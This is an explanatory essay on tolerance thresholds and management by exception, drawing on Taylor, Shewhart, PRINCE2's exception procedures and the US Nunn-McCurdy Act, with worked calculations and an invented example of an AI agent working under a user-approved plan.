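# Tolerance thresholds and management by exception: when a deviation from an approved plan needs fresh approval

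## What is a tolerance, and what does it mean to manage by exception?

A tolerance is a preset limit on how far the cost, duration or scope of a piece of work may depart from an approved plan before the approver must decide again. Management by exception is the practice of letting the people doing the work decide everything within tolerance and refer only what falls outside it to the approver.

Arrangements like this exist wherever one party is responsible for work that another carries out. In PRINCE2, a British project-management method, project managers make the day-to-day decisions and senior people step in only when the work breaches a tolerance, as Knowledge Train's *Exception management in PRINCE2* explains. American law sets cost-growth limits for large defence programmes. Some consumer-protection rules require a firm to ask its customer again when an agreed price goes up. Now that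 AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, their users face the same question of when they should expect to hear from the system again after approving a plan.

### The basic terms

The baseline is the set of approved figures for cost, time and scope from which people measure any deviation. Under Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, the British government's official vocabulary for running projects, an approved baseline can change only through a formal procedure called change control. Otherwise the delegate could avoid the limits by quietly editing the figures. The same glossary defines a tolerance as the agreed deviation above and below the baseline permitted "without escalation to the next level of management", and it allows tolerances for schedule, cost, quality, scope, benefit and risk. Deviation below the baseline matters too, since a project that comes in far under budget has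 also departed from its plan, possibly because the team left something out.

Suppose a board approves a project at $100,000, with a cost tolerance of 10 per cent either way. If B is the baseline and x is the cost, the deviation is

d = (x − B) / B

and a breach occurs when d is greater than 0.10 or less than −0.10, which here means a cost above $110,000 or below $90,000. The rule also has to specify what x is. It could be the money already spent, or it could be the forecast for the finished project. Say the team has spent $60,000 and done half the work. If the second half costs as much as the first, the total will be $120,000, so a rule with a forecast trigger fires now, while $50,000 of the permitted money is still in the bank. A rule that looks only at actual spending would wait until that money had gone. PRINCE2 works from forecasts, and its name for a forecast breach is an exception.

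Escalation means passing a decision to the person who has the authority to make it. Re-approval is that person's fresh decision to continue, change the plan or stop. Government Project Delivery uses the word "termination" for stopping early because the work is no longer needed or viable or has become too risky. If the board decides to continue and replaces the $100,000 with $120,000, it has rebaselined the project. The measured deviation drops to zero, and a 10 per cent tolerance now allows up to $132,000, 32 per cent above the figure the board first approved. It is therefore useful to keep the original and current baselines separate and to record which one a limit refers to.

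A tolerance also differs from a gate, which is a decision point that planners fix in advance at an important moment in a project. A gate happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the work stays within tolerance, the approver may hear nothing between gates.

### What a breach sets off

When people say a limit "kicks in", they often don't specify whether they mean a notice, a pause or a new decision. One of these can happen without the others more often than one might expect.

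With a notice, the approver learns of the breach while the work continues, as when a phone company texts a customer whose data allowance is nearly exhausted. With a pause, the work stops. A prepaid card that runs out of money stops the spending, though nobody has decided anything and the cardholder may not even know. In software, such a cap is called a hard limit: the program halts the work regardless of what the person or system doing it would otherwise do. A new decision requires the approver to look at the changed situation and choose. The work doesn't strictly have to pause for this, since a board can deliberate while the builders keep building.

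Of a notice, a pause and a new decision, only the new decision is re-approval. An approver who doesn't respond to a notice may have agreed, or may not have opened it. A pause protects the remaining money but can leave work half-finished, which is sometimes worse than either the old state or the new one. A new decision demands the most of the approver, who has to find the time and understand enough of what has happened to choose sensibly. Many disputes about whether a limit "works" depend on which of these three responses its author intended.

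### Where the idea came from

Frederick Winslow Taylor was an American engineer whose "scientific management" reorganised factory work around measured standards. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1903) described the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who feels he must initial or stamp each one and believes this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor instead recommended what he called the exception principle. The manager should receive only condensed, comparative reports, and an assistant should first mark every departure from past averages or from the standard, including both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager could then see how things stood in a few minutes and spend the day on policy and on judging his senior people.

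The opposite fault appears a few paragraphs earlier in the same book. Some owners let each workman choose his own methods and promised to hold him responsible for results. In ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, by Taylor's (surely rhetorical) count, the workman got his freedom but nobody called him to account until his output was almost a scandal. Both faults make approval mean little. An approver who receives every change has too many to review properly, while one who receives none may end up with work they never agreed to.

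A tolerance is a middle way between the two, and *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception* (2022) offers an explanation of why it can work. Organisations draw up budgets early in a period, when they have time to think, and enforce them later, when they have less. The paper models a threshold as a compressed message from the planning stage to the manager who has to exercise control. The threshold carries enough of the reasoning behind the budget for the manager to exercise control effectively without recovering all of it. This is a mathematical model, not a study of real firms, but it does clarify that an approver who sets a limit is deciding in advance, while there is time to think, what will deserve attention later.

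Taylor's principle had two gaps. It covered which reports to read, but not what people on the shop floor could do without permission. It also left the assistant to judge how large a deviation had to be to count as an exception.

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked on how large a deviation should be before anyone acts on it. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) starts from the fact that no process repeats itself exactly. Nobody can write a row of identical letter a's, for example. Some of the variation comes from many small influences that nobody can trace, which Shewhart called chance causes. Some comes from an assignable cause, which an engineer could find and remove. Shewhart devised control limits to show when to look for an assignable cause. Engineers leave the process alone while the measurements stay inside the limits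 and search for the cause when a measurement falls outside them.

One of his examples follows two types of apparatus through a year of monthly inspections. In May the inspectors found 15 defective pieces of type A among 498, which is 3.01 per cent. In February they had found 3 defective pieces of type B among 99, which is 3.03 per cent. The figure for type A was an alarm and the figure for type B was not. The reason lies in how Shewhart drew the limits, at

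p ± 3 √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the average fraction defective over the year and n is the average number of pieces inspected in a month. The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the monthly figure would scatter by luck alone, and it shrinks as n grows. Type A had a p of 0.0109 and an n of about 483, so its upper limit was roughly 2.5 per cent. For type B, with a p of 0.0095 and an n of about 149, the limit comes to roughly 3.3 per cent. Three bad pieces in a small batch can easily be luck; fifteen in a batch of 498 probably aren't, and engineers did later find at least some of the causes behind type A's bad months. The multiplier of 3 was an economic choice, a balance between the cost of hunting for trouble that does not exist and the cost of missing trouble that does.

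Shewhart had some evidence that the method worked. Across about thirty telephone items that the Bell system made by the million, the proportion under control rose from 68 per cent in 1923–24 to 84 per cent by the latter part of 1926, as engineers removed the causes that the limits had helped them find. The average defect rate fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent. There was no comparison group, so other improvements in those years may explain part of the change. Shewhart thought this evidence one-sided, because it showed that points outside the limits had causes worth finding but not whether points inside had them too. He then used other cases to test that.

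Applying the formula for control limits directly to tolerances would be a mistake. A control limit is calculated from the past behaviour of a repeated process, while a tolerance on a plan is a person's judgement of how much more money or time would still be acceptable. A house extension, for example, happens only once, so there is no past data from which to calculate a standard deviation. Even if there were, the owner's bank balance might be the tighter constraint.

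By the 1960s the idea had its modern name and its own book, Bittel's (1964) *Management by exception*, subtitled "systematizing and simplifying the managerial job". Taylor had introduced the principle in a single paragraph about reports, and Shewhart had built a statistical test for factory output, but Bittel presented it as a system for the manager's job in general. The idea spread widely enough that a 1971 U.S. Army logistics article, *Management by Exception*, could treat it as doctrine everyone in the field already knew. Managers were to fix the boundaries, spend only enough effort to keep supplies within them, and concentrate on the items that strayed outside.

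Yet Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that hardly anyone had written down what an exception is, and that nobody can manage by exception without a definition. Lewis proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause", which is close to Shewhart's idea, and spent most of the article on what counts as significant. An approved plan with numerical tolerances avoids part of this problem because both sides agree on the figures beforehand. Anything that exceeds them is an exception, whether or not anyone can yet identify the cause.

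An approver who is kept out of the detail is called in when the detail matters most. Sidney Dekker and David Woods studied this problem in air traffic management, where designers were considering making controllers supervisors who step in only for exceptions. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), they argued that intervening early is difficult and intervening late is no easier, because the controller must then take over a situation that may already be deteriorating. In their view, computer support that flags exceptions doesn't remove the dilemma, because the moment to intervene then depends on a device's threshold, which typically comes too early or too late. The argument applies less strongly to a building project, where the approver has days to catch up, than to air traffic control, where the controller has minutes at most. But it suggests that setting the right limit isn't enough,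 and that whoever is called in also needs enough information to make the decision.

### An AI agent with an approved plan

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task for a user. It is usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The program feeds each result back to the model, which then selects the next action. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something stops the process, and a long task may take hundreds of steps. Many agents can read the relevant material and write a plan before changing anything. The agent starts to act once the user has approved the plan, perhaps with corrections. The user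 often does something else while the agent works, which is much of the appeal of using one.

In an invented example, a user who looks after the code of a small web shop wants an agent to convert 40 files from JavaScript to TypeScript, a stricter version of the same language. The agent reads the files, which are in two folders named checkout and catalogue, and proposes a plan. It will convert the 40 files, change nothing outside the two folders, spend $20 on model usage (providers commonly charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes), finish in 3 hours, and stay away from live data, meaning the shop's real orders and customer records. She approves the plan and goes into a meeting.

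The plan's baseline is 40 files, two folders, $20 and 3 hours, or 50 cents and four and a half minutes per file. The ban on live data seems different, since it is hard to imagine what exceeding it by 10 per cent would mean. The plan sets no tolerance, so her approval could mean anything from requiring the agent to come back at a cost of $20.01 to covering whatever the conversion turns out to require. Like Taylor's manager with his stamp, she could tell the agent to ask before every edit and every test, but at two questions per file she would have to answer 80 questions in three hours, or one every two and a quarter minutes.

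While she is in her meeting, any of the following might happen:

- A 41st file in the catalogue folder turns out to need converting, because ten of the original 40 depend on it.
- The converted files will run only if the agent changes one line in a third folder.
- After 10 files the agent has spent $9. At that rate the whole job will cost $36, though more than half of the $20 is still there.
- Spending reaches $20 with 39 files done.
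- The agent finishes all 40 files in 50 minutes for $6, without running any tests. The plan had not mentioned tests.
- A proper test of the checkout code has to place an order, and the only database within the agent's reach is the live one.

She would probably approve the 41st file if asked. She might be less comfortable with the 42nd through the 60th, though each would be as reasonable as the one before. Which of these changes should the agent check with her before continuing, and which could it leave in a note for her to read after the meeting?

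## How does PRINCE2 decide that a project must go back to its board?

Under PRINCE2, a project manager has to go back to the board when the forecast for the current stage falls outside the tolerances the board set for it. Taylor had left an assistant to judge which deviations the manager should see. PRINCE2 replaces that judgement with agreed limits, although somebody still has to make the forecast.

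*Managing Successful Projects with PRINCE2* (2017), the sixth edition of the official manual, describes the procedure in detail. Its publisher was AXELOS, then a joint venture between the British government and the outsourcing company Capita. PeopleCert, an examinations company, has since published a seventh edition, which keeps the main parts of the procedure and adds a tolerance for sustainability. In PeopleCert's *What's New in PRINCE2 7?*, Tanja van den Akker, one of the co-authors, explains that the method no longer has minimum requirements, only its principles and the agreed tolerances.

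### Four levels of authority

The organisation that commissions a project, which the seventh edition calls the business layer, sits above the project and outside it. It sets tolerances for the whole project and appoints a project board to direct it. The board consists of an executive, who answers for the business case (the document that justifies the project), and representatives of the users and suppliers. The board divides the project into stages, authorises them one at a time, and sets tolerances for each. The project manager runs each stage from day to day and agrees tolerances for each work package, a defined piece of the work, with the team manager who will deliver it.

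The limits fit inside one another, as an invented example shows. A hospital wants to replace its appointment system in 24 months, and its management allows the project two months either way. The board splits the work into four stages of six months and gives the project manager three weeks either way on the 26-week second stage. The project manager then gives the team moving the patient records 12 weeks, with one week's tolerance. If that team runs four days late, the team manager deals with it and the board does not need to discuss it.

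PeopleCert's *The PRINCE2 Foundation Examination Sample Paper 1* (2023), which quotes the seventh edition at length, describes tolerances as "limits of delegated authority". Authority is delegated because decisions should be made as close as possible to the people who have the knowledge to make them. *PRINCE2 2009* points out that, without limits, a manager who refers every small deviation to the board leaves it doing the manager's job, while one who quietly corrects deviations may later have to explain why the board didn't hear about the problem sooner.

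### The seven kinds of tolerance

The seventh edition, as quoted in PeopleCert's *Sample Paper 2*, lists seven aspects of a plan that need a tolerance. The benefits example in the table comes from that paper, and the other examples come from Knowledge Train, a training company. The last column follows prince2.wiki's *Progress*.

| Tolerance | Example | Where the project's limit is written down |
|---|---|---|
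| Time | A stage may end up to two weeks from its planned date | Project plan |
| Cost | Spending may differ from the budget by 5 per cent either way | Project plan |
| Scope | The team must deliver every essential feature, with 20 per cent flexibility on the optional ones | Project plan |
| Quality | Software must meet between 98 and 100 per cent of its specified functions | Descriptions of the products |
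| Benefits | The extra income from a sales project may be 2 per cent above or below the estimate | Business case |
| Risk | The threats to a project may cost up to 10 per cent of the budget together, and no single one more than 5 per cent | Business case |
| Sustainability | A building project's carbon emissions may differ from the target by 5 per cent either way | Business case |

These widths are only examples, since each level of management sets its own. Not every kind of tolerance applies at every level. A team manager normally has no benefits tolerance, because the benefits of an appointment system appear only once patients can book with it. Quality limits are set for each product, whichever stage or package produces it.

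Time and cost tolerances have a lower limit as well as an upper one. *Exceptions in PMI and PRINCE2*, a comparison of two approaches to project management, uses a 24-month project with a tolerance of two months. Any finish between month 22 and month 26 is acceptable, so a forecast of month 21 is an exception, as is a forecast of month 27. An underspend may mean that the team has left something out. It also means, as Rebel's Guide to PM's *How to manage project tolerances (with PRINCE2 7 guide)* argues, that the project has tied up money the organisation could have used elsewhere. The two limits need not be equally far from the target, and a board might accept 10 per cent over budget but 20 per cent under. A lower limit makes less obvious sense for sustainability. Read literally, the table's example would send a building project back to its board for emitting 6 per cent less carbon than planned,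 which is perhaps worth asking about but hardly a serious problem.

A tolerance also allows only for the ordinary inaccuracy of a plan, and under the sixth edition nobody may use it to pay for new requests. Suppose the hospital's doctors ask for text-message reminders, which would add 1 per cent to the cost. A cost tolerance of 5 per cent doesn't cover them, even if the project is exactly on budget. The money has to come from a separate change budget, an increase in the project's funds, or dropping something else.

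AXELOS recommends a change budget unless the board expects few changes, partly because it reduces trivial exceptions. The board can let someone else approve changes from this budget, with limits on the cost of any single change and on the total for a stage. The limit on the total addresses the web-shop owner's problem with her 42nd to 60th files, where individually reasonable additions might have added up to too much.

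### From a forecast to a new plan

The hospital's team starts moving patient records at the beginning of month 8. Six weeks later, in month 9, it has moved only a third of them, because many are duplicates that someone has to check by hand. At that pace the package will take 18 weeks, but its limit is 13. The limit is still seven weeks away, but the team manager can already see that the team will exceed it, so he or she must raise an issue with the project manager.

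The project manager records the issue in the issue register, the project's log of matters that need formal handling, and works out its effect on the rest of the project. AXELOS warns that a detailed analysis can take enough time and effort to cause a deviation of its own. Under the seventh edition, as quoted by PeopleCert, the manager may make whatever adjustments are needed while the forecast for the stage stays within tolerance. If the manager could make up the delay elsewhere in the stage, the board would not need to decide. Here, all the later work in the stage depends on the records, so the stage will end six weeks late. This exceeds its three-week tolerance, so the board has to decide.

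The project manager writes an exception report. Knowledge Train's *PRINCE2 glossary* defines it as covering the situation, its impact, the available options, a recommendation, and the consequences of that recommendation. Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report* also calls for factual evidence of the deviation. For the hospital, this would include the number of records moved each week. The options might be to accept the delay, hire people to check duplicates, or leave the oldest records in the old system. If the matter is urgent, prince2.wiki's *Exception report* suggests telling the board in person first and following up in writing. It also recommends a polite reminder if the executive is slow to respond.

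The board can then do several things. It can remove the cause of the problem, widen the tolerance, take more time to think, reject the recommendation, or ask for an exception plan. Widening the tolerance and replacing the plan may sound like the same concession, but they leave different figures behind:

- The board could widen the stage's tolerance from three weeks to seven. The baseline stays at 26 weeks, and everyone can still see that the stage is running six weeks late.
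- It could approve an exception plan with a baseline of 32 weeks. The measured deviation falls to zero, and if the tolerance is still three weeks, the stage may now take 35 weeks, nine more than the board first approved.

The second course is rebaselining. The original figures should survive it, since the sixth edition requires a changed baseline to become a new version and recommends archiving the old one, though people may not consult the archive.

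If the board asks for an exception plan, the project manager prepares one at the same level as the plan it will replace. An exception plan for a stage runs from the present to the end of that stage. The board reviews the plan at an exception assessment, which resembles its normal review at the end of a stage. According to *Directing Projects with PRINCE2 46 Authorize a Stage or Exception Plan*, the board's only decision by then is whether to go ahead on the basis of the new plan. Stopping may be the better business choice, and the organisation can still pursue the original aim by closing the project in an orderly way and starting another with a more realistic baseline.

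The sixth edition also requires the project's business justification to be reviewed again whenever someone raises an exception, so the procedure amounts to re-approval. Without that review, a board could spend its whole meeting on how to recover six weeks and never ask whether the hospital still needs the system.

### When the board cannot approve the overrun

A six-week delay to one stage would make the hospital finish in a little under 25½ months, still within the project's limit of 26, so the board could settle the matter itself. But the project manager also updates the plan for the later stages and finds that they involve the same kind of records, which will add another seven weeks. The total delay is now 13 weeks, or three months, and the forecast finish is month 27.

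With a baseline of 24 months, the forecast deviation is

(27 − 24) / 24 = 12.5%

while the tolerance is 2/24, or about 8.3 per cent. The project is only in month 9 and hasn't missed its final deadline or any other, yet its own board has lost the authority to direct it. The board must refer the matter to the hospital's management, and the executive recommends what to do. The board may still ask the project manager to draw up an exception plan, this time for the whole project, but the hospital's management decides whether to accept it.

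The same principle applies at every level. The business layer gave the board authority over a project of 22 to 26 months, so the board cannot approve 27 months by itself. If it could, it could presumably approve 30 later. US law takes a related approach to large defence programmes, where large enough cost growth requires a decision by someone above the programme's own managers.

### Why the trigger is a forecast

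In month 9 the hospital has 18 months of forecast work left. To finish by month 26, it must cut one of those months, about 6 per cent, which it might do by hiring a few people or leaving out an optional feature. If the rule applied only after an actual breach, the hospital's management would get the question at the end of month 26, with one month of work left and too late for hiring to help.

The difference is just as large if the right decision is to stop. If the project spends the same amount each month, stopping at the end of month 9 avoids two thirds of the forecast total (18/27), while stopping at the end of month 26 avoids less than 4 per cent (1/27). An approver who hears only of actual breaches keeps the formal right to stop the project, but by then can save almost nothing by using it. This is the main argument for a forecast trigger, and it explains why the seventh edition, as quoted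 by PeopleCert, calls for the next level to be alerted "as early as possible".

Forecasts can also prevent false alarms. If the hospital buys all its servers in the first month, spending to date will be far ahead of a steady monthly budget, though the final cost may be exactly as planned. Project spending is uneven in any case. AXELOS describes a typical curve shaped like the letter S, with lower spending at the beginning and end than in the middle. A rule that simply compared the share of money spent with the share of time elapsed would therefore misfire fairly often. (A formula for forecasting final cost from the work actually completed comes later.)

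But a forecast can be wrong, and early forecasts are usually the least certain. The hospital's team may speed up once it has learned to spot duplicates, and its management will then have spent an afternoon on an overrun that never happens. PRINCE2 doesn't settle how certain a forecast has to be. The sixth edition defines an exception as a deviation that people can forecast *will* happen, but its description of each manager's duties refers to forecasts that tolerances are *likely* to be exceeded. If the hospital's best estimate were 25½ months, with a 40 per cent chance of going past 26, this probably wouldn't be an exception under either wording, though many approvers would want to know about it.

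### What the rule can miss

A problem can be serious without being an exception. Suppose the hospital's chief database engineer resigns and the forecast finish moves from month 24 to month 25, which is still within tolerance. PMExams' *PRINCE2 Practitioner v7 Progress, Reports, and Exceptions*, a guide for examination candidates, says the manager should not escalate an issue inside tolerance merely because it sounds alarming. If managers escalated whatever worried them, the board would be back to reading everything, which the method is meant to prevent.

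The strict answer is easier to accept when the tolerances cover what the board cares about. An engineer's resignation might leave the time and cost forecasts within their limits but push the project past its risk tolerance, in which case the board would hear of it as an exception. If the project had limits only for time and cost, as many presumably do in practice, the project manager would deal with the resignation without telling the board or mention it in the next highlight report, which goes to the board at regular intervals whether or not there is an exception. The manager can also ask the board for advice on an issue. The seventh edition, as PeopleCert quotes it, adds that a decision should move up a level when it could affect other areas of the project. That test doesn't depend on a number, and it is hard to reconcile with the examination guide's advice.

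A more awkward weakness is that PRINCE2 depends on the project manager's own forecast. The manager decides whether to forecast a finish at month 25.9 or month 26.1, and loses some freedom at 26.1. A hopeful assumption about how fast the team will work next month is enough to distort the forecast, even if nobody lies, and a manager who has promised a date has good reason to be hopeful.

PRINCE2's main defence is project assurance, a separate check on the project on behalf of the board's members. The people who do it confirm progress against the tolerances for themselves. Board members can do this work personally or delegate it, including to someone outside the organisation, but they remain accountable for it. But as *PRINCE2 34 Controlling a Stage (CS) part 9* describes the 2005 edition, assurance staff who notice a possible deviation should tell the project manager, which doesn't help much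 if the manager is playing it down. AXELOS's *Why control is not a dirty word in PRINCE2 projects* also warns boards to use assurance sparingly, because reviewing daily activity is the most expensive control they have. A board that cannot afford to check everything might at least check the forecasts that fall just inside a limit.

### How people use tolerances in practice

There is plenty of guidance on how to set a tolerance, but it is hard to find empirical studies of how often projects raise exceptions, how early they do so, or whether they finish closer to plan than projects without tolerances. Much of the guidance comes from companies that sell PRINCE2 training and have an interest in the method's reputation.

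The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. In an article on slow decision-making published by AXELOS, a consultant recalls a large organisation that was setting up a shared back office for business units in several countries. After a couple of months the project already seemed to be off track. Interviews suggested that the project manager escalated every issue because he didn't know which decisions he could take alone. The consultant and the organisation agreed to hold a workshop on when he needed to escalate. The story plausibly illustrates what happens when nobody has defined the limits, but it is one case, told by someone recommending the method.

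ILX's *Understanding tolerances in PRINCE2 Project Management* (2025) describes what goes wrong when limits exist but are badly set. Tight tolerances leave the manager no room for normal variation, wide ones can delay escalation, and some organisations apply them inconsistently from one stage to the next. These problems are plausible, but ILX, another training company, gives no figures for how common they are. The procedure also depends on boards being willing to reject exception plans, and there seems to be no published count of how often they do.

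## How does US law force a new decision when a programme's cost grows?

Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Secretary of Defense must cancel a major weapons programme whose cost per unit has grown by 25 per cent over its current baseline, unless he or she certifies to Congress that the programme meets five conditions. Growth of 15 per cent requires only a report. A PRINCE2 board can choose its own tolerances, but these percentages are the same for every programme under the act, and only Congress can change them.

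The act applies to major defence acquisition programmes, except highly sensitive classified ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the usual qualifying cost is $525 million for research and development or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 prices.

### How the law measures growth

The law uses two measures of unit cost:

programme acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) / number of units

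procurement unit cost = procurement / number of units

Growth in either unit cost can cause a breach. Suppose the Air Force plans to buy 100 aircraft, with $2 billion for development, $8 billion for procurement and nothing for construction. The programme acquisition unit cost is $100 million and the procurement unit cost is $80 million. If development runs $1.6 billion over, the programme acquisition unit cost rises by 16 per cent and the procurement unit cost does not change. If procurement rises by 15 per cent instead, the procurement unit cost reaches the reporting threshold, while the programme acquisition unit cost grows by only 12 per cent.

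The thresholds appear in the U.S. Code's *Cost Growth—Unit Cost Reports (Nunn-McCurdy)*, which occupies sections 4371 to 4377 of title 10:

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15 per cent | At least 30 per cent |
| Critical | At least 25 per cent | At least 50 per cent |

Any one of these is enough. There is no lower limit, so a programme that comes in far under budget doesn't breach anything.

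The comparison has used constant dollars, which exclude inflation, since Congress changed the law in 1994. Before then, inflation counted as cost growth, so rising prices could push a programme towards a breach even if the work was going as planned.

Both measures are forecasts, although the law refers to a unit cost that "has increased". They include the estimated cost of units not yet built, so a programme can breach a threshold years before it has spent more than its approved total. The act resembles PRINCE2 in relying on forecasts.

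Neither measure includes operation and support, which analysts put at two thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016. An average can also hide growth in individual units. The estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9 and 24.0 per cent since the 2008 budget, but the programme as a whole had not breached a threshold. The Pentagon can choose to address this by designating parts of a programme as subprogrammes with their own unit costs.

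### From the programme manager to Congress

Within 30 days after the end of each quarter, the programme manager reports unit costs to the service acquisition executive, the official in charge of buying for the Army, Navy or Air Force. But a manager who has "reasonable cause to believe" that growth has reached the significant threshold must report it immediately.

PRINCE2 doesn't make clear how certain a forecast must be before a manager escalates it. The "reasonable cause" standard doesn't specify a probability either, but it suggests that a manager can't wait for proof.

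After the manager reports, the acquisition executive and then the secretary of the military department must each determine whether the cost has crossed a threshold. The manager's report alone does not establish a breach in law. If the secretary finds that the cost has crossed a threshold, he or she must notify Congress in writing within 45 days. That period runs from the end of the quarter or, for an immediate report, from the day the manager submitted it. Congress also receives a Selected Acquisition Report, which covers the reasons for the increase, the people responsible for controlling costs, and what they propose to do about it.

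A significant breach triggers only a notice. Congress can hold a hearing or cut the programme's budget, but nobody has to make a new decision unless the breach is critical.

The Pentagon defends the intermediate steps by arguing that early signs of a breach can be premature and that senior officials may still be able to reduce costs or drop part of the work. The steps also add delay. The Congressional Research Service calculated that up to 255 days could pass between a manager's reasonable belief in a critical breach and the Secretary of Defense's certification, or 285 at some times of year. The maximum counted from the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred rose from 97 days in 1983 to 195 by 2016. Some analysts complained that the process often spanned two budget cycles, so that Congress had funded the programme again before knowing whether it would survive.

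After a breach, a department that files everything on time can keep signing contracts until the Secretary has made a decision. The act freezes new money for a programme's major contracts only as a penalty for not reporting, when Congress doesn't receive the required report or, for a critical breach, the certification. The freeze continues for 30 days of continuous session after the missing documents arrive.

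### How cancellation became the default

The act began as a way to embarrass the Pentagon. In 1981, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, Senator Sam Nunn proposed requiring the department to report cost growth to Congress. His amendment passed 94–0 and applied for one year. Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy led the effort to make the requirement permanent in 1982. McCurdy reasoned that the prospect of a bad reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public would force senior officials to ask whether a programme was still worth its new price.

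John Tower, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". His objection is weaker for a measure based on forecasts than for one based on money already spent, but it is fair when the forecast itself comes late.

Even the early versions of the law required a certification when growth exceeded 25 per cent. Without it, the programme lost access to new funds, but the law didn't end the programme. Congress changed this in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 because it was concerned that programmes with chronic cost growth kept going and that it wasn't learning why their costs had grown. Since then, the Secretary "shall terminate" a programme after a critical breach unless he or she certifies it within 60 days of the Selected Acquisition Report's due date.

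Before certifying, the Secretary has to find the root cause of the growth. He or she must also estimate the cost of finishing the programme as it stands, the cost with reduced requirements, the rough cost of alternatives, and how much money other programmes would have to give up. The certification then has to state that:

- continuing the programme is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability for less money;
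- the Pentagon's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it; and
- its management structure is adequate to control the cost.

The condition about priority has no close equivalent in PRINCE2's procedure. The hospital's board had to ask whether a new appointment system was still worth its cost, but it didn't have to name the ward that would go without new beds. Most of the other conditions depend on the judgement of the Secretary, who heads the department that wanted the weapon. Only the cost estimate needs another official's agreement, and that official works for the Secretary. Programmes have rarely been cancelled under this law.

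Certification lets the programme continue but doesn't approve a new plan for it. The Secretary must restructure the programme to deal with the root cause and rescind its most recent milestone approval. A milestone is a gate. Passing Milestone B, for example, lets a programme enter engineering and manufacturing development. Until the programme has passed the gate again, it can't enter new contracts, take up options or extend the scope of existing contracts, unless the official responsible for the milestone personally decides that the restructuring requires it. A critical breach therefore requires a fairly quick decision about whether to continue the programme and a slower one about its new scope, schedule and cost.

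### Why the law keeps the original baseline

The 2009 reform would have had less effect if the Pentagon could still avoid a breach by changing the baseline. In the first permanent version of the act, the baseline for an established programme was the previous year's annual report, so a programme's cost could grow by 14 per cent every year and never reach the 15 per cent threshold. In 1994 Congress tied the baseline to a description of the programme that officials prepare before each major milestone. Resets became less frequent, but each one still returned measured growth to zero.

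In 2006 Congress added the original baseline as a second point of comparison. The effect is easiest to see with a programme that starts at $100 million per unit and grows by 14 per cent three times, with a new baseline after each rise:

| Rise | New unit cost | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $114.00 million | 14% | 14% |
| Second | $129.96 million | 14% | 29.96% |
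| Third | $148.15 million | 14% | 48.2% |

After two rises, the programme's unit cost is 29.96 per cent over the original baseline, just below the 30 per cent threshold for a significant breach. The third rise takes it well past that threshold. A fourth would bring the total to 68.9 per cent, which is a critical breach. Under the older rule, ten such rises would have multiplied the unit cost by 3.7 without a report to Congress.

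According to the Pentagon, the change immediately moved 11 programmes that had not been in breach under the old rule into the significant breach category.

The department's policy, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2016, also forbids revising the current baseline to avoid a breach. It allows a revision at a milestone, after a breach or a fully funded restructuring, or when the programme has changed so much that the old figures are impractical. That last ground gives the department a fair amount of discretion. The original baseline is a more dependable protection because it is in the statute, whereas the department can rewrite its own policy.

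But officials can revise the original baseline after a critical breach, when the programme gets a new plan. This makes some sense, since a programme with a realistic new estimate shouldn't remain in breach permanently. It also means that the programmes with the worst overruns are the ones that get a new original baseline.

### When a smaller order looks like an overrun

A programme's unit cost can rise because it is buying fewer units. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 of the first version of the Small Diameter Bomb, then cut the order to 12,600 after reviewing its stocks and expected use. The cost of buying each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme acquisition unit cost rose by 17 per cent, which put the programme in significant breach.

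The reason is that development and other fixed costs don't shrink with the order. If F is the total of these costs, the reported figures imply that

F / 12,600 + 23,000 = 1.17 × (F / 24,000 + 24,000)

which gives an F of about $166 million. Spread over 24,000 bombs, that is roughly $6,900 each. Spread over 12,600, it is roughly $13,200 each, which outweighs the $1,000 saving on the purchase. On the same figures, the cost of the whole programme fell from about $742 million to $456 million. The law required a report of cost growth on a programme that had become almost 40 per cent cheaper.

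The taxpayer was paying more for each bomb once development was included, and Congress might reasonably want to know that. But the Pentagon's managers had not lost control of the cost, so a procedure designed to punish bad management would have been a poor response. Such cases are fairly common. The Congressional Research Service found that cuts in the number of units directly caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021.

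The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2012 created an exception for changes in quantity. After a critical breach, a programme can keep its milestone approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have grown by less than 5 per cent over the current baseline and less than 10 per cent over the original. The change in quantity must not have resulted from rising costs, delay or trouble in meeting the requirements. Otherwise, a programme could overrun, cut its order to save money, and blame the whole increase on the smaller order. The Secretary must also determine in writing that the ordinary procedure would probably cost the department more than it was worth.

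If the Pentagon had cut the bomb order to 8,000 and still paid $23,000 for each, the unit cost would have risen by about 41 per cent, a critical breach. Calculated at the original quantity, the unit cost would have fallen by about 3 per cent, so the programme could have qualified for the exception. The Secretary would still have had to certify the programme or cancel it, because the exception only lets a programme keep its milestone approval, without needing a new one, and skip the regular reviews that follow. The real case was a significant breach, which requires only the report, so the exception wouldn't have helped.

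### Sentinel since 2024

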